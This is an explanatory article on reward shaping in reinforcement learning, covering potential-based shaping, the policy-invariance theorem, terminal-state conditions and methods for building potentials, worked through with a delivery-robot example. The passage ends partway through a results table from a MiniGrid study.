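# Reward shaping as a way to give reinforcement learning agents preferences

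## What a shaping reward is and how it carries a designer's preference

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, with numerical rewards as its only feedback. The designer adds a second reward to the one that defines the task. Some designers do this to make learning faster. Others do it because they care how the program does the task, which the task's own reward does not measure. The name comes from animal training. The central theorem dates from 1999, and researchers have since applied reward shaping to robots, simulated cars and teams of game-playing programs.

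### States, returns and a delivery robot

The learner is the *agent*, and what it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent is in a *state* s, takes an *action* a, arrives in a new state s′ and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) uses the standard model, a Markov decision process, which consists of the states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

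The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The *return* of an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and an optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds.

Suppose a delivery robot has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It earns a reward of 1 on the move that reaches the goal and 0 on every other move. Two routes lead to the goal, and they split at the first move. The short route takes 4 moves, and its second and third moves enter carpet cells. The long route takes 6 moves and avoids the carpet. On the short route, the reward comes at the fourth move and is discounted three times, so the return is 0.9³ = 0.729. On the long route, the return is 0.9⁵ = 0.590. A well-trained robot therefore takes the short route. Its designer would prefer that it avoid the carpet, but the reward doesn't include that preference.

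Such comparisons use two functions. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. Under the robot's best policy, V at the start is 0.729, and so is Q for the first step of the short route, while Q for the first step of the long route is 0.590. The *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much higher its expected return is than the policy's average in that state. The first step of the long route has an advantage of −0.139.

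The robot begins without these numbers and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, it keeps a table of Q estimates and after each move corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. If every entry starts at zero, the corrections change nothing until the robot happens to reach the goal. The first arrival raises only the estimate for the last move. The next trip raises the estimate for the move before it, and so on backwards, so the robot has to complete the short route four times before the estimate for its first move rises above zero. Other methods adjust the policy directly instead of using a table, making actions with a positive advantage more likely, but they also have nothing to learn from before the first reward. As Devidze points out,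 an agent in that position keeps acting at random, and in a long task it may do so for a very long time.

### From animal training to R + F

Animal trainers face the same difficulty, since they cannot reward a trick that the animal never performs. In *How to Teach Animals*, a short magazine article from 1951, the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained how to get round it, using the example of teaching a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. The trainer first pairs a click with food until the click itself works as a reward. Then the trainer clicks for any movement. Once the dog is moving about, the trainer clicks only when it turns towards the cupboard, then only when it steps nearer, then only when it brings its nose close to the handle. A delay of even one second in giving the click destroys much of the effect. Skinner compared the process to a sculptor shaping a lump of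 clay, and promised results within five minutes.

That promise was partly a bluff. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner and two students first shaped behaviour by hand in 1943, when they taught a pigeon to bowl in a Minneapolis flour mill, but Skinner had never trained a dog this way when he wrote the 1951 article. The following year a magazine brought him a Dalmatian to train, and within twenty minutes he had it running up a wall. Peterson also credits the article with the first printed use of the word "shaping".

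The same article describes a case of shaping gone wrong. A busy mother answers her child only when it raises its voice. She gets used to the new volume, and then answers only when the child is louder still. Her attention is a reward, and a reward strengthens the behaviour that earns it, whatever the trainer intended. She is therefore training the child to be annoying, which she does not want.

Reinforcement learning took up the idea in the 1990s. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, for example, drew on behavioural psychology for an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place at the same time. But the procedure changed on the way. Skinner's trainer has one reward to give and keeps raising the standard for it. In reinforcement learning the task already comes with a reward, and the designer puts another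 on top:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

R is the *task reward* and F is the *shaping reward*. The designer often multiplies F by a number w, the *shaping weight*, to set how much it counts. In the classical form, the agent trains on R + F and the designer judges it on R alone. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces this form to Skinner. If F pays the delivery robot a little for each step towards the goal, the robot gets a reward to learn from on its first move instead of its fourth.

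Adding a shaping reward may change the task, because, as *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) explains, the reward function identifies the task. An agent ranks behaviours solely by their return, so a designer's preference can enter through the reward only by changing that ranking. For the delivery robot, the short route's return under R is 0.139 higher than the long route's. If the discounted shaping reward on the long route exceeds that on the short route by more than this, the robot's best policy under R + F is to go round the carpet. If the difference is smaller, the best policy still crosses the carpet, even though the designer wanted the robot to avoid it.

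### Learning guidance and lasting preferences

A designer can add F for two different reasons. One is *learning guidance*, where F is meant to help the agent find good behaviour sooner without changing how it behaves once trained. The other is a *lasting preference*, where F is meant to change which behaviour is optimal, so that the robot still avoids the carpet after training ends.

A shaping reward F that is good for guiding learning can be bad for giving the agent a preference. For guidance, the designer wants *policy invariance*, which means that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping rewards have this property if they reward the agent for changes in a score attached to each state. This method, called potential-based shaping, works poorly for protecting a carpet. However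 high a score the designer gives to bare floor, the short route across the carpet remains optimal, and a robot that learns its task properly will take it.

The opposite mistake is easier to make. Suppose another designer is indifferent to the carpet and only wants the robot to learn quickly. This designer gives a single bonus of 0.2 for reaching a landmark, a doorway one move along the long route. The long route is now worth 0.590 + 0.2 = 0.790, against 0.729 for the short one, so the robot permanently takes the long route. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a one-time milestone bonus can change which behaviour earns the most reward, and that a bonus at every step is worse because it can favour longer trips or a delayed finish. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that practical shaping still often consists of rewards for particular events,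 as in the built-in rewards of the cooking game Overcooked, and that the invariance guarantee does not cover them.

The best evidence of how often researchers mix up the two purposes comes from self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning, and judged that 13 had shaped the reward. For example, the added terms rewarded the car for keeping near the centre of the lane or steering straight, or penalised it for changing lanes. These are rules of thumb for good driving, but they can produce bad driving. A penalty on lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues admit that the count involves some judgement because most papers never mention shaping, but that omission is itself the problem. Of the ten papers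 they studied in detail, eight had shaped rewards. None of the eight stated which part of the reward was the task and which part was help, and none discussed policy invariance. Only one described an unwanted consequence. Its cars missed the best racing line, partly because the reward function encouraged them to stay in the middle of the track.

A designer can easily miss this kind of damage. Shaping may speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and the early part of the learning curve shows only the improvement. Most of the eight papers also compared their trained cars on measures other than return. When such a car crashes often, a reader cannot tell whether it learned badly or learned well from a reward that made crashing worthwhile.

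Concerns about learning can also distort how designers define the task. For nine of the reward functions, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving scores the same as leaving the car parked. In all nine, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver of 16 or 17, though one of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply. One reason for such lenient penalties is that a beginner crashes all the time, and with a realistic penalty it would correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but object to weakening the penalty in the task reward, since the agent's current skill has no bearing on how bad a collision is. They would keep that penalty at its proper size and use a separate, temporary shaping term to soften it early in training.

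Training on R + F and judging on R works well when F is only meant to guide learning, but not when F is meant to instill a lasting preference. Judged on R alone, a robot that has learned to avoid the carpet, as the designer wanted, scores 0.590, while a robot that crosses it scores 0.729. The designer therefore needs a second measure, such as the number of carpet cells entered per trip, and has to decide how much task return to give up for a clean carpet.

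Whether a penalty for carpet crossings belongs in the task reward depends on why the designer dislikes them. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, not how. Knox and colleagues build on that advice by separating measures of outcomes from hints about behaviour. Fuel cost is an outcome, and an agent that uses more fuel to avoid collisions can be better off overall if the weights are right. Closeness to the lane centre is a hint, and an agent that pursues it hard enough will give up things that matter. If crossings wear out the carpet and that wear matters in itself, the penalty measures an outcome and belongs in the task reward. If "keep off the carpet" merely stands in for "drive carefully", it is a hint, and the designer should expect the robot to avoid the carpet but drive carelessly everywhere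 else. Even when the penalty measures an outcome, it is useful to write it as a separate term, F, so that the designer can report the task return and the shaped return side by side and see how much task return the agent gives up to satisfy the preference.

### Adding a reward and its neighbours

People use "reward shaping" loosely for almost any change to an agent's feedback. Bahrpeyma proposes a stricter division into four classes, based on what happens to the task reward R. The classes are his own rather than standard terms. He designed them for methods that revise their signal during training, but the same distinctions apply to a fixed signal.

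The first class, addition, is the only one he counts as shaping proper. The designer keeps R and adds F to it. An example is a penalty for each carpet cell on top of the reward of 1 for a delivery.

In the second class, the designer replaces R with a substitute. For example, the designer might collect people's ratings of delivery trips, train a model to predict the ratings, and reward the robot with the model's output alone. Training then no longer uses the delivery reward, so asking whether the optimal policies are "unchanged" makes sense only if someone can show how the substitute relates to the original. Much of the training of language models on human judgements works this way.

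The third class redistributes the task's own reward. The designer can spread it over the trip, for instance by giving the robot 0.25 for each of the four moves on the short route. The rewards still add up to 1 before discounting, but they arrive sooner. Bahrpeyma also places relabelling in this class. If the robot ends up in the kitchen by mistake, the designer scores the trip as if the kitchen had been the destination, so the robot still learns something about reaching kitchens from a failed delivery. Relabelling does not in general preserve the episode's original return.

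Methods in the fourth class leave the reward unchanged and act on another part of the learning system, such as the choice of actions, the size of the policy updates or the order of the agent's tasks. A person guides the robot in this way by overruling it whenever it is about to turn onto the carpet. The short route still scores better under the robot's rewards, so the preference may last only as long as the person keeps intervening.

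The division matters because the theorems on policy invariance apply directly only to added rewards. A replacement or a redistribution needs its own proof. A component's class also depends on how it is used. A model of people's ratings is a replacement if the robot trains only on the model's output, but a shaping reward if the designer adds that output to the reward for delivering the parcel.

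## Shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent at first learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because they had rewarded it for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away. Such a loop is a *positive cycle*, meaning that the agent earns net shaping reward on each lap and can gain by circling without ever reaching the goal.

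Suppose an agent moves along a line of cells, with a reward of −1 for each move, 100 for reaching the far end, and no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every move forward, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. An agent that shuffles back and forth then gains 1 with every pair of moves and, given enough time, collects far more than 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move back, each pair totals −2, as it did before shaping. Parr (2024) states the general rule in the lecture slides *Shaping*: without discounting, the shaping rewards around any cycle should sum to zero. Rewarding the agent for changes in a score attached to each state ensures this, because the changes sum to zero over any path that returns to its starting state.

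### The theorem and its proof

The score is the *potential function* Φ. With a discount factor, the reward for a change in score becomes

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the exact form of potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every Markov decision process, whatever values the designer chooses for Φ, subject to some conditions on how a task ends.

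To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards along a path. For three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. The same cancellation, known as telescoping, works for any number of moves T and leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the task ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, which makes the term zero. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts.

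This is true of every path, so it is also true of the average over paths in a random environment. Starting from any state s with any action a, under any policy,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)  and  V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

where the primes mark values under R + F. Within a state, every action's value shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions stays as it was. The advantages stay too, because Φ(s) cancels when V′ is subtracted from Q′. An action that is best under R + F is therefore best under R, and the reverse.

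Ng and colleagues derived the same identity from the Bellman equation, which expresses the optimal Q-value of an action as its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for R and rearranging gives the equation for R + F.

Because the identity holds for all policies, it also covers near-optimal ones. If a policy's return under R + F is 0.01 below the best possible, its return under R is also 0.01 below the best possible. This matters in practice because training seldom reaches the exact optimum.

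### How the robot gets its carpet penalty back

Suppose the delivery robot's designer tries to protect the carpet with a potential of −0.5 on carpet cells and 0 everywhere else, including the goal. On the short route, the robot then receives these shaping rewards:

| Move | Robot arrives on | Shaping reward | Discount | Contribution to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bare floor | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
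| 2 | carpet | 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.45 | 0.9 | −0.4050 |
| 3 | carpet | 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0405 |
| 4 | goal | 0.9 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.3645 |

The contributions sum to zero. By the time the robot steps off the carpet, positive shaping rewards have fully offset the penalty for stepping on. The long route never touches carpet, so its shaping rewards are all zero. The returns under R + F are therefore the same as before, 0.729 for the short route and 0.590 for the long one, and the robot's best policy still crosses the carpet. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the offsetting rewards grow to match it, as they do when a potential of −500 makes the penalty for stepping on 450.

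A robot that drives around on the carpet collects a reward of 0.05 each time it moves from one carpet cell to another. Even if it does this for ever, those rewards, discounted back to the moment of entry, total 0.45, which only offsets the penalty for entering the carpet. Bahrpeyma makes the general point that individual moves around a loop may well earn positive shaping reward. The cancellation prevents a policy from raising its total by looping.

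The later reward exactly cancels the earlier penalty only if the designer includes γ in the formula, and Parr notes that people sometimes skip it. Suppose the designer uses F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with a potential of −1 on the carpet. The robot gets a penalty of 1 on the second move and a reward of 1 on the fourth, but the reward is discounted more because it comes later. The sum is −0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171, which lowers the short route's return to 0.558. The long route, at 0.590, is now better, so by omitting γ the designer has accidentally given the robot a lasting preference.

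### Terminal states and time limits

The proof depends on the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) being out of the agent's control. This is why Φ must be bounded in an endless task. If Φ could grow without limit, the agent might find a path along which it rises as fast as γᵀ falls, and the leftover term would permanently add to that path's return. Without discounting, Ng and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches an end state with no further rewards, and they require Φ to be zero there.

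Shaping needs the most care in tasks that can end in several ways. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, each one move from a state with a potential of 0. The first goal has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. The agent should choose the first goal, but under R + F the first gives 100 + 10γ and the second gives 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

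Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last move, but the 2017 paper explains that this fails because the same imbalance can occur one move earlier, in the states next to the goals. His solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, so that the last move cancels whatever the agent has gained or lost through changes in potential. Any other constant shared by all the goals would also work without discounting, but with discounting it is multiplied by γᵀ, which depends on how long the agent takes.

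A designer can break this condition without thinking about potentials. Suppose the robot gets an extra 0.3 on every move. In an endless task, this bonus doesn't change the best policy, because every policy collects the same amount of it. The bonus is equivalent to potential-based shaping with Φ = −3 everywhere, because 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3. But the robot's episodes end when it delivers the parcel. Delivering in four moves earns 0.729 plus about 1.03 in bonuses, whereas driving around for ever earns 3, so the best policy is never to deliver the parcel. If the designer sets the goal's potential to zero, the last move gives a shaping reward of 3 instead of 0.3. Delivering then earns 3.729, which is more than the robot gets by driving around for ever.

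Grześ also treats a time limit as the end of an episode. If the program stops an episode after three moves, a robot on the short route is still on the carpet, and later shaping rewards have not fully offset the penalty for stepping onto it. Its shaping rewards sum to 0.9³ × (−0.5), or about −0.36. The program should therefore treat the potential of that state as zero in that episode, even though the state keeps its potential of −0.5 in episodes where the robot passes through it.

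That rule fits a learner that ignores rewards after the cut. Many programs cut episodes only for convenience and add the learner's estimate of the rewards that would have followed. A correct estimate under R + F already includes −Φ(s_T), the discounted total of the shaping rewards still to come. The designer should then leave the potential at its usual value, because setting it to zero would subtract Φ(s_T) twice.

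### Other reward changes that are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. According to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, if F is not potential-based, then there are some transition probabilities and some task reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. Bahrpeyma notes that readers sometimes take this to mean that every useful shaping reward must be potential-based. That does not follow, because the designer's environment may be different from the one in which F fails.

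If the one-time bonus for reaching the doorway on the long route is reduced from 0.2 to 0.1, it does no harm in the present building. The long route is then worth 0.590 + 0.1 = 0.690, still less than the short route's 0.729. But the bonus is not potential-based, because the robot never has to give it back. In a larger building where the two routes take 8 and 10 moves, the short route is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.478 and the long one 0.9⁹ + 0.1 = 0.487, so the same bonus makes the robot take the long route.

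A designer who doesn't know the environment well can therefore rely only on adding potential-based terms and multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, a change Ng and colleagues take from utility theory. Knowing the environment allows other changes, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They were studying reward learning, in which a program infers a reward function from data such as demonstrations. Several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, so it matters which differences between them affect behaviour.

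For a fixed environment, they proved that a new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a was already optimal in s under R. Here E is the average over the possible next states s′. Ψ plays the part of the optimal value function under the new reward. The condition means that the old best actions still reach this value and all other actions still fall short of it, by any amount. Potential-based shaping satisfies it with Ψ = V* − Φ, where V* is the optimal value function under R. So does fining the robot 5 for setting out on the long route, since the long route was already worse. But a designer who knows which actions are best in advance has little need of shaping.

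Another safe change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the robot's wheels slip a little to the left or right on every move, with equal probability, and the designer adds 1 for a slip to the left and subtracts 1 for a slip to the right. The additions average zero for every action, so no policy gains from them. If a new wheel then makes the robot slip left 60% of the time on tiled floors, each move on tiles earns an average of 0.2 extra, which gives the robot an unintended reason to seek out tiles. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward altered in this way can have any expected value, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the new environment. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because its additions cancel along every path, however likely the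 path is.

Fewer reward changes leave behaviour unchanged when an agent keeps some randomness in its choices. A Boltzmann policy, for example, picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage under the optimal policy and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. Suppose β = 10 and the robot chooses only between the two routes. The long route has an advantage of −0.139, so the robot takes it about 20% of the time. If the designer doubles every reward, the optimal policy stays the same, but the advantage becomes −0.277 and the robot takes the long route only 6% of the time. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the advantages, so the robot still takes the long route about 20% of the time. Skalse and colleagues proved that for Boltzmann policies, and for policies trained to earn reward while staying as random as possible, the only changes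 that preserve behaviour are potential-based shaping, moving reward between outcomes without changing the average, and combinations of the two.

### The same effect from initial Q-values

For an agent that learns from a table of Q-values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the table's initial values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward but starts with Q₀ plus Φ(s) in every entry for state s. He proved that, given the same experiences, the two agents make identical updates to their tables throughout learning.

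The robot's first trip over the carpet illustrates the proof. The shaped robot's table starts with all zeros. When it steps onto the carpet it receives −0.45, so the error it corrects is −0.45 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.45. The unshaped robot receives 0, but its entries for carpet cells start at −0.5, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.45. On the next move both errors are 0.05, and on the final move, which earns the task reward of 1, both are 1.5. Wiewiora's proof extends this by induction. If the two tables have changed by the same amounts so far, the next errors are equal, so the tables keep changing by the same amounts.

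The two agents' Q-tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values within a state therefore makes both agents behave the same way. Such rules include always taking the highest-valued action, taking it except for occasional random moves, and softmax, which uses the same exponential weighting as a Boltzmann policy.

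The equivalence helps explain policy invariance. With a suitably decreasing learning rate and enough experience of every action, Q-learning converges to the correct values from any starting table. The designer's dislike of the carpet is a wrong initial estimate, which the robot's experience corrects. Wiewiora also concluded that where the states fit in a table, one can skip the shaping rewards and fill in the table with Φ at the start.

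The equivalence fails for an agent whose choices depend on the absolute size of its Q-values, such as one that explores whenever its best estimate is below some threshold. Wiewiora extended the result from Q-learning to Sarsa and other methods that correct each estimate using the next one, but left continuous state spaces as an open question. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence holds for arbitrary learning rules or for neural networks. A network has no separate entry for each state, so correcting its estimate for one carpet cell also changes its estimates for other cells. These limits don't affect the invariance theorem, which concerns the task's optimal policies and not how an agent learns them.

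### What a potential can still influence

A potential can carry advice about how to do the task, such as "the goal is this way" or "carpets usually lead to dead ends". If the advice is right, the robot may learn sooner, and if it is wrong, the robot eventually unlearns it through experience. A potential can also encode a wish to keep the carpet clean, but the task reward contains no evidence for or against that wish. Once the robot knows the true returns of its routes, the wish has no effect on which one is best.

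The shaping reward can still break a tie between equally good routes. Suppose the building has a bare corridor that also leads to the goal in four moves. Both routes are worth 0.729, with or without the shaping reward, so both are optimal. While the robot is learning, its first step onto the carpet brings an immediate −0.45 and lowers its estimate for that move, while its estimate for the corridor stays at zero. The robot is then more likely to try the corridor, reach the goal that way and keep using that route. This keeps the carpet clean without reducing the task return. But if a box blocks the corridor and going round it adds two moves, a robot that learns the new layout properly will go back to the carpet.

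A similar result holds when several agents learn together. The usual standard is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, even if each agent has its own potential. They also proved the converse, that any other form of shaping may change the equilibria in some game. A game can have several equilibria, some better than others, and the proof does not show which one the agents will learn.

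The potential must also be zero at terminal states when there are several agents. Grześ demonstrates this with a two-move game that can end with a payoff of 10, 9 or −10. Without shaping, ending at −10 is never an equilibrium, because one of the agents can always steer the game to the payoff of 9 with its first action. If the designer gives the state worth −10 a large enough potential and doesn't set it to zero at the end, ending there becomes an equilibrium.

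Shaping can still influence agents that never find the best policy. A robot whose training stops early may have learned about the charge of 0.45 for entering the carpet but not about the refund. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, so a designer may want to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the set of best ones. Potential-based shaping does that because it shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant, but it can still change where an imperfect learner gets stuck. Bahrpeyma reports experiments with neural networks in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well the shaping worked, although in the ideal theory it should make no difference.

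Parr comments that a terrible potential can waste an agent's effort, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. This is a problem for a designer who wants the agent to have a lasting preference. If a robot with a carpet potential still takes a longer route to avoid the carpet, more training or a better algorithm will probably remove that behaviour.

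## Choosing a potential that speeds up learning

The invariance theorem applies to the policy an agent ends up with if it learns its task perfectly. It doesn't guarantee how quickly the agent learns or limit the damage it does while learning. A delivery robot with a badly chosen potential may spend much of its training pushing against a wall, or drive down the stairs more often than a robot trained without shaping.

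Many reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour, but agents learn faster from some than from others. Littman (2022) recommends rewards that make the best action clearly better than the rest and that reduce how far ahead the agent has to look. Potential-based shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, so it can't widen the gap between the best action and the rest. It can only speed up learning by reducing how far ahead the agent has to look.

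### Why a good potential helps

The ideal potential is V*, the optimal value function. On the robot's short route, V* before each of the four moves is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With Φ = V*, the first move earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0. Every other move on that route also earns 0, including the last, where the task reward of 1 cancels the lost potential. The first step of the long route earns 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.729 = −0.139, which equals its advantage. After one move, the robot gets information that it would otherwise need several complete trips to work out.

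Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, use *reward horizon* to mean how far ahead an agent must look. A task has a reward horizon of H if, from every state on the optimal policy's path, the agent can find the best first move by solving only the next H moves, and the rewards aren't too noisy. Without shaping, the robot's horizon at the start is 4, because no shorter plan reaches the goal. Shaping with Φ = V* reduces it to 1. If the robot has four actions and its moves never go wrong, it has 4⁴ = 256 plans to compare without shaping and 4 with it. Laud and DeJong designed an algorithm that tries all such plans, and proved that its learning time grows exponentially with the reward horizon. The learning time also depends on how many states near-optimal behaviour is likely to visit, but not on the total number of states.

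They also tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They took a shaping reward that already worked well and gave it either after every action or as an average every 5 or 15 actions. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes when the reward came after every action, 2,700 when it came every 5 actions, 4,500 when it came every 15, and 7,000 without shaping. The signal was accurate in every version, so the experiment shows how delay slows learning but doesn't test the effect of an inaccurate signal.

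A good value estimate can also save the agent from exploring whole regions. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, assume that the designer has a rough estimate of V* and a factor β such that V* is never more than β times the estimate. Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 10 and the estimate for the left-hand corridor is 3. If β is 2, the corridor is worth at most 6, so the agent can abandon it after a few visits to its entrance. If β is 4, the limit is 12, so the agent has to explore further. Gupta and colleagues proved a bound on the reward lost during learning. Its main term depends on the states that remain after this pruning, not on all the states.

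In their simulated mazes, the estimate helped most when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor and half the maze was irrelevant. It helped much less in a single corridor, where there was only one way to explore. The proof doesn't apply directly to potential-based shaping, because their algorithm uses the estimate to scale the bonuses for rarely visited states and to cap the agent's own value estimates, and never adds F to the reward.

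### Ways to build a potential

Practical potentials only approximate V*, usually using distance to the goal. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential estimated a state's value as minus the number of steps to the goal, ignoring obstacles, divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential to see how much the scale mattered.

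For tasks with stages, a designer can count subgoals. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. With n stages completed and an estimated t steps for the whole task, Ng and colleagues set

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

The 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is on average halfway to its next target. A search program can estimate the distance better when obstacles matter. *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban* (2021) uses A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, to derive the potential for a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse.

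Another approach is to solve a simplified version of the task and use its value function as the potential. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues did this for three Atari games in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024). For Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, they removed the cars, which left only 177 states. For Q\*Bert, where the player recolours tiles, they removed the enemies but still had over a million states. For Venture, they kept only the problem of finding the treasure rooms.

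The shaped agent learned Freeway faster than the same network without shaping, but it finished below a larger network that learned from the screen image. In Q\*Bert it matched the image-based network with about a quarter of the experience, and in Venture it beat all the others by a wide margin. Venture rewards the player only after a long sequence of actions, so the potential had more delay to remove. Canonaco and colleagues used no potential inside Venture's treasure rooms because the best path there depends on where the monsters are, and a potential that ignored them would have misled the agent.

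The amount of detail in the simplified task is therefore a trade-off. *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a detailed one gives useful guidance but can take too long to solve. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a newer source of potentials, vision-language models, which a later section covers.

The cheapest source is the agent itself. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set

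Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a)

where Q is the agent's current estimate, the maximum runs over the actions and η is a scale that the designer chooses. The potential changes as the estimate improves. They tested it on 40 Atari games with six non-zero values of η. Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games, including 5 where they more than doubled, and fell in 6. The median score rose from about 45% to 60% of the human level. These results are somewhat flattering, because the counts use the best η for each game, chosen after the runs.

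It is also unclear why the method works. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that learning converges for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With the discount factor of 0.99 in their Atari runs, the upper limit is about 0.005, but the best results came with η near 2. Negative values, which the proof covers, did worse than η = 10. The potential also contains no outside knowledge. If the delivery robot has never reached the goal and all its estimates are zero, its potential is zero everywhere and gives no guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues also proved that, for one simple learning rule, the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. The rule in their Atari experiments is more complicated, but some of the gain may come from similar changes to the updates rather than better guidance.

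### Straight lines and shortest paths in MiniGrid

A potential based on distance to the goal can use the straight-line distance, which may run through a wall, or the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared the two in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They registered the main comparisons in advance and ran 160 training runs, ten for each combination of task, reward and field of view.

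The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In one task, a wall with a single opening blocked the way. In the other, the barrier was lava, and entering it ended the episode with no reward. The layout changed every episode. The agent saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of the grid and had no memory. It trained for 3 million steps with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly. Each potential was the negative of the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start and set to zero at the goal and in lava.

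Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured learning by the area under the success curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for agents that learn sooner. The table gives differences in area under the curve, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path minus straight line | +0.39 [0.18, 0.60] | +0.34 [0.15, 0.54] | −0.02 [−0.12, 0.06] | −0.17 [−0.46, 0.09] |
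| Shortest path minus no shaping | +0.27 [0.09, 0.48] | +0.35 [0.18, 0.54] | −0.01 [−0.11, 0.09] | −0.29 [−0.57, −0.02] |
| Straight line minus no shaping | −0.12 [−0.39, 0.16] | +0.02 [−0.23, 0.26] | +0.02 [−0.06, 0.09] | −0.12 [−0.16, −0.07] |

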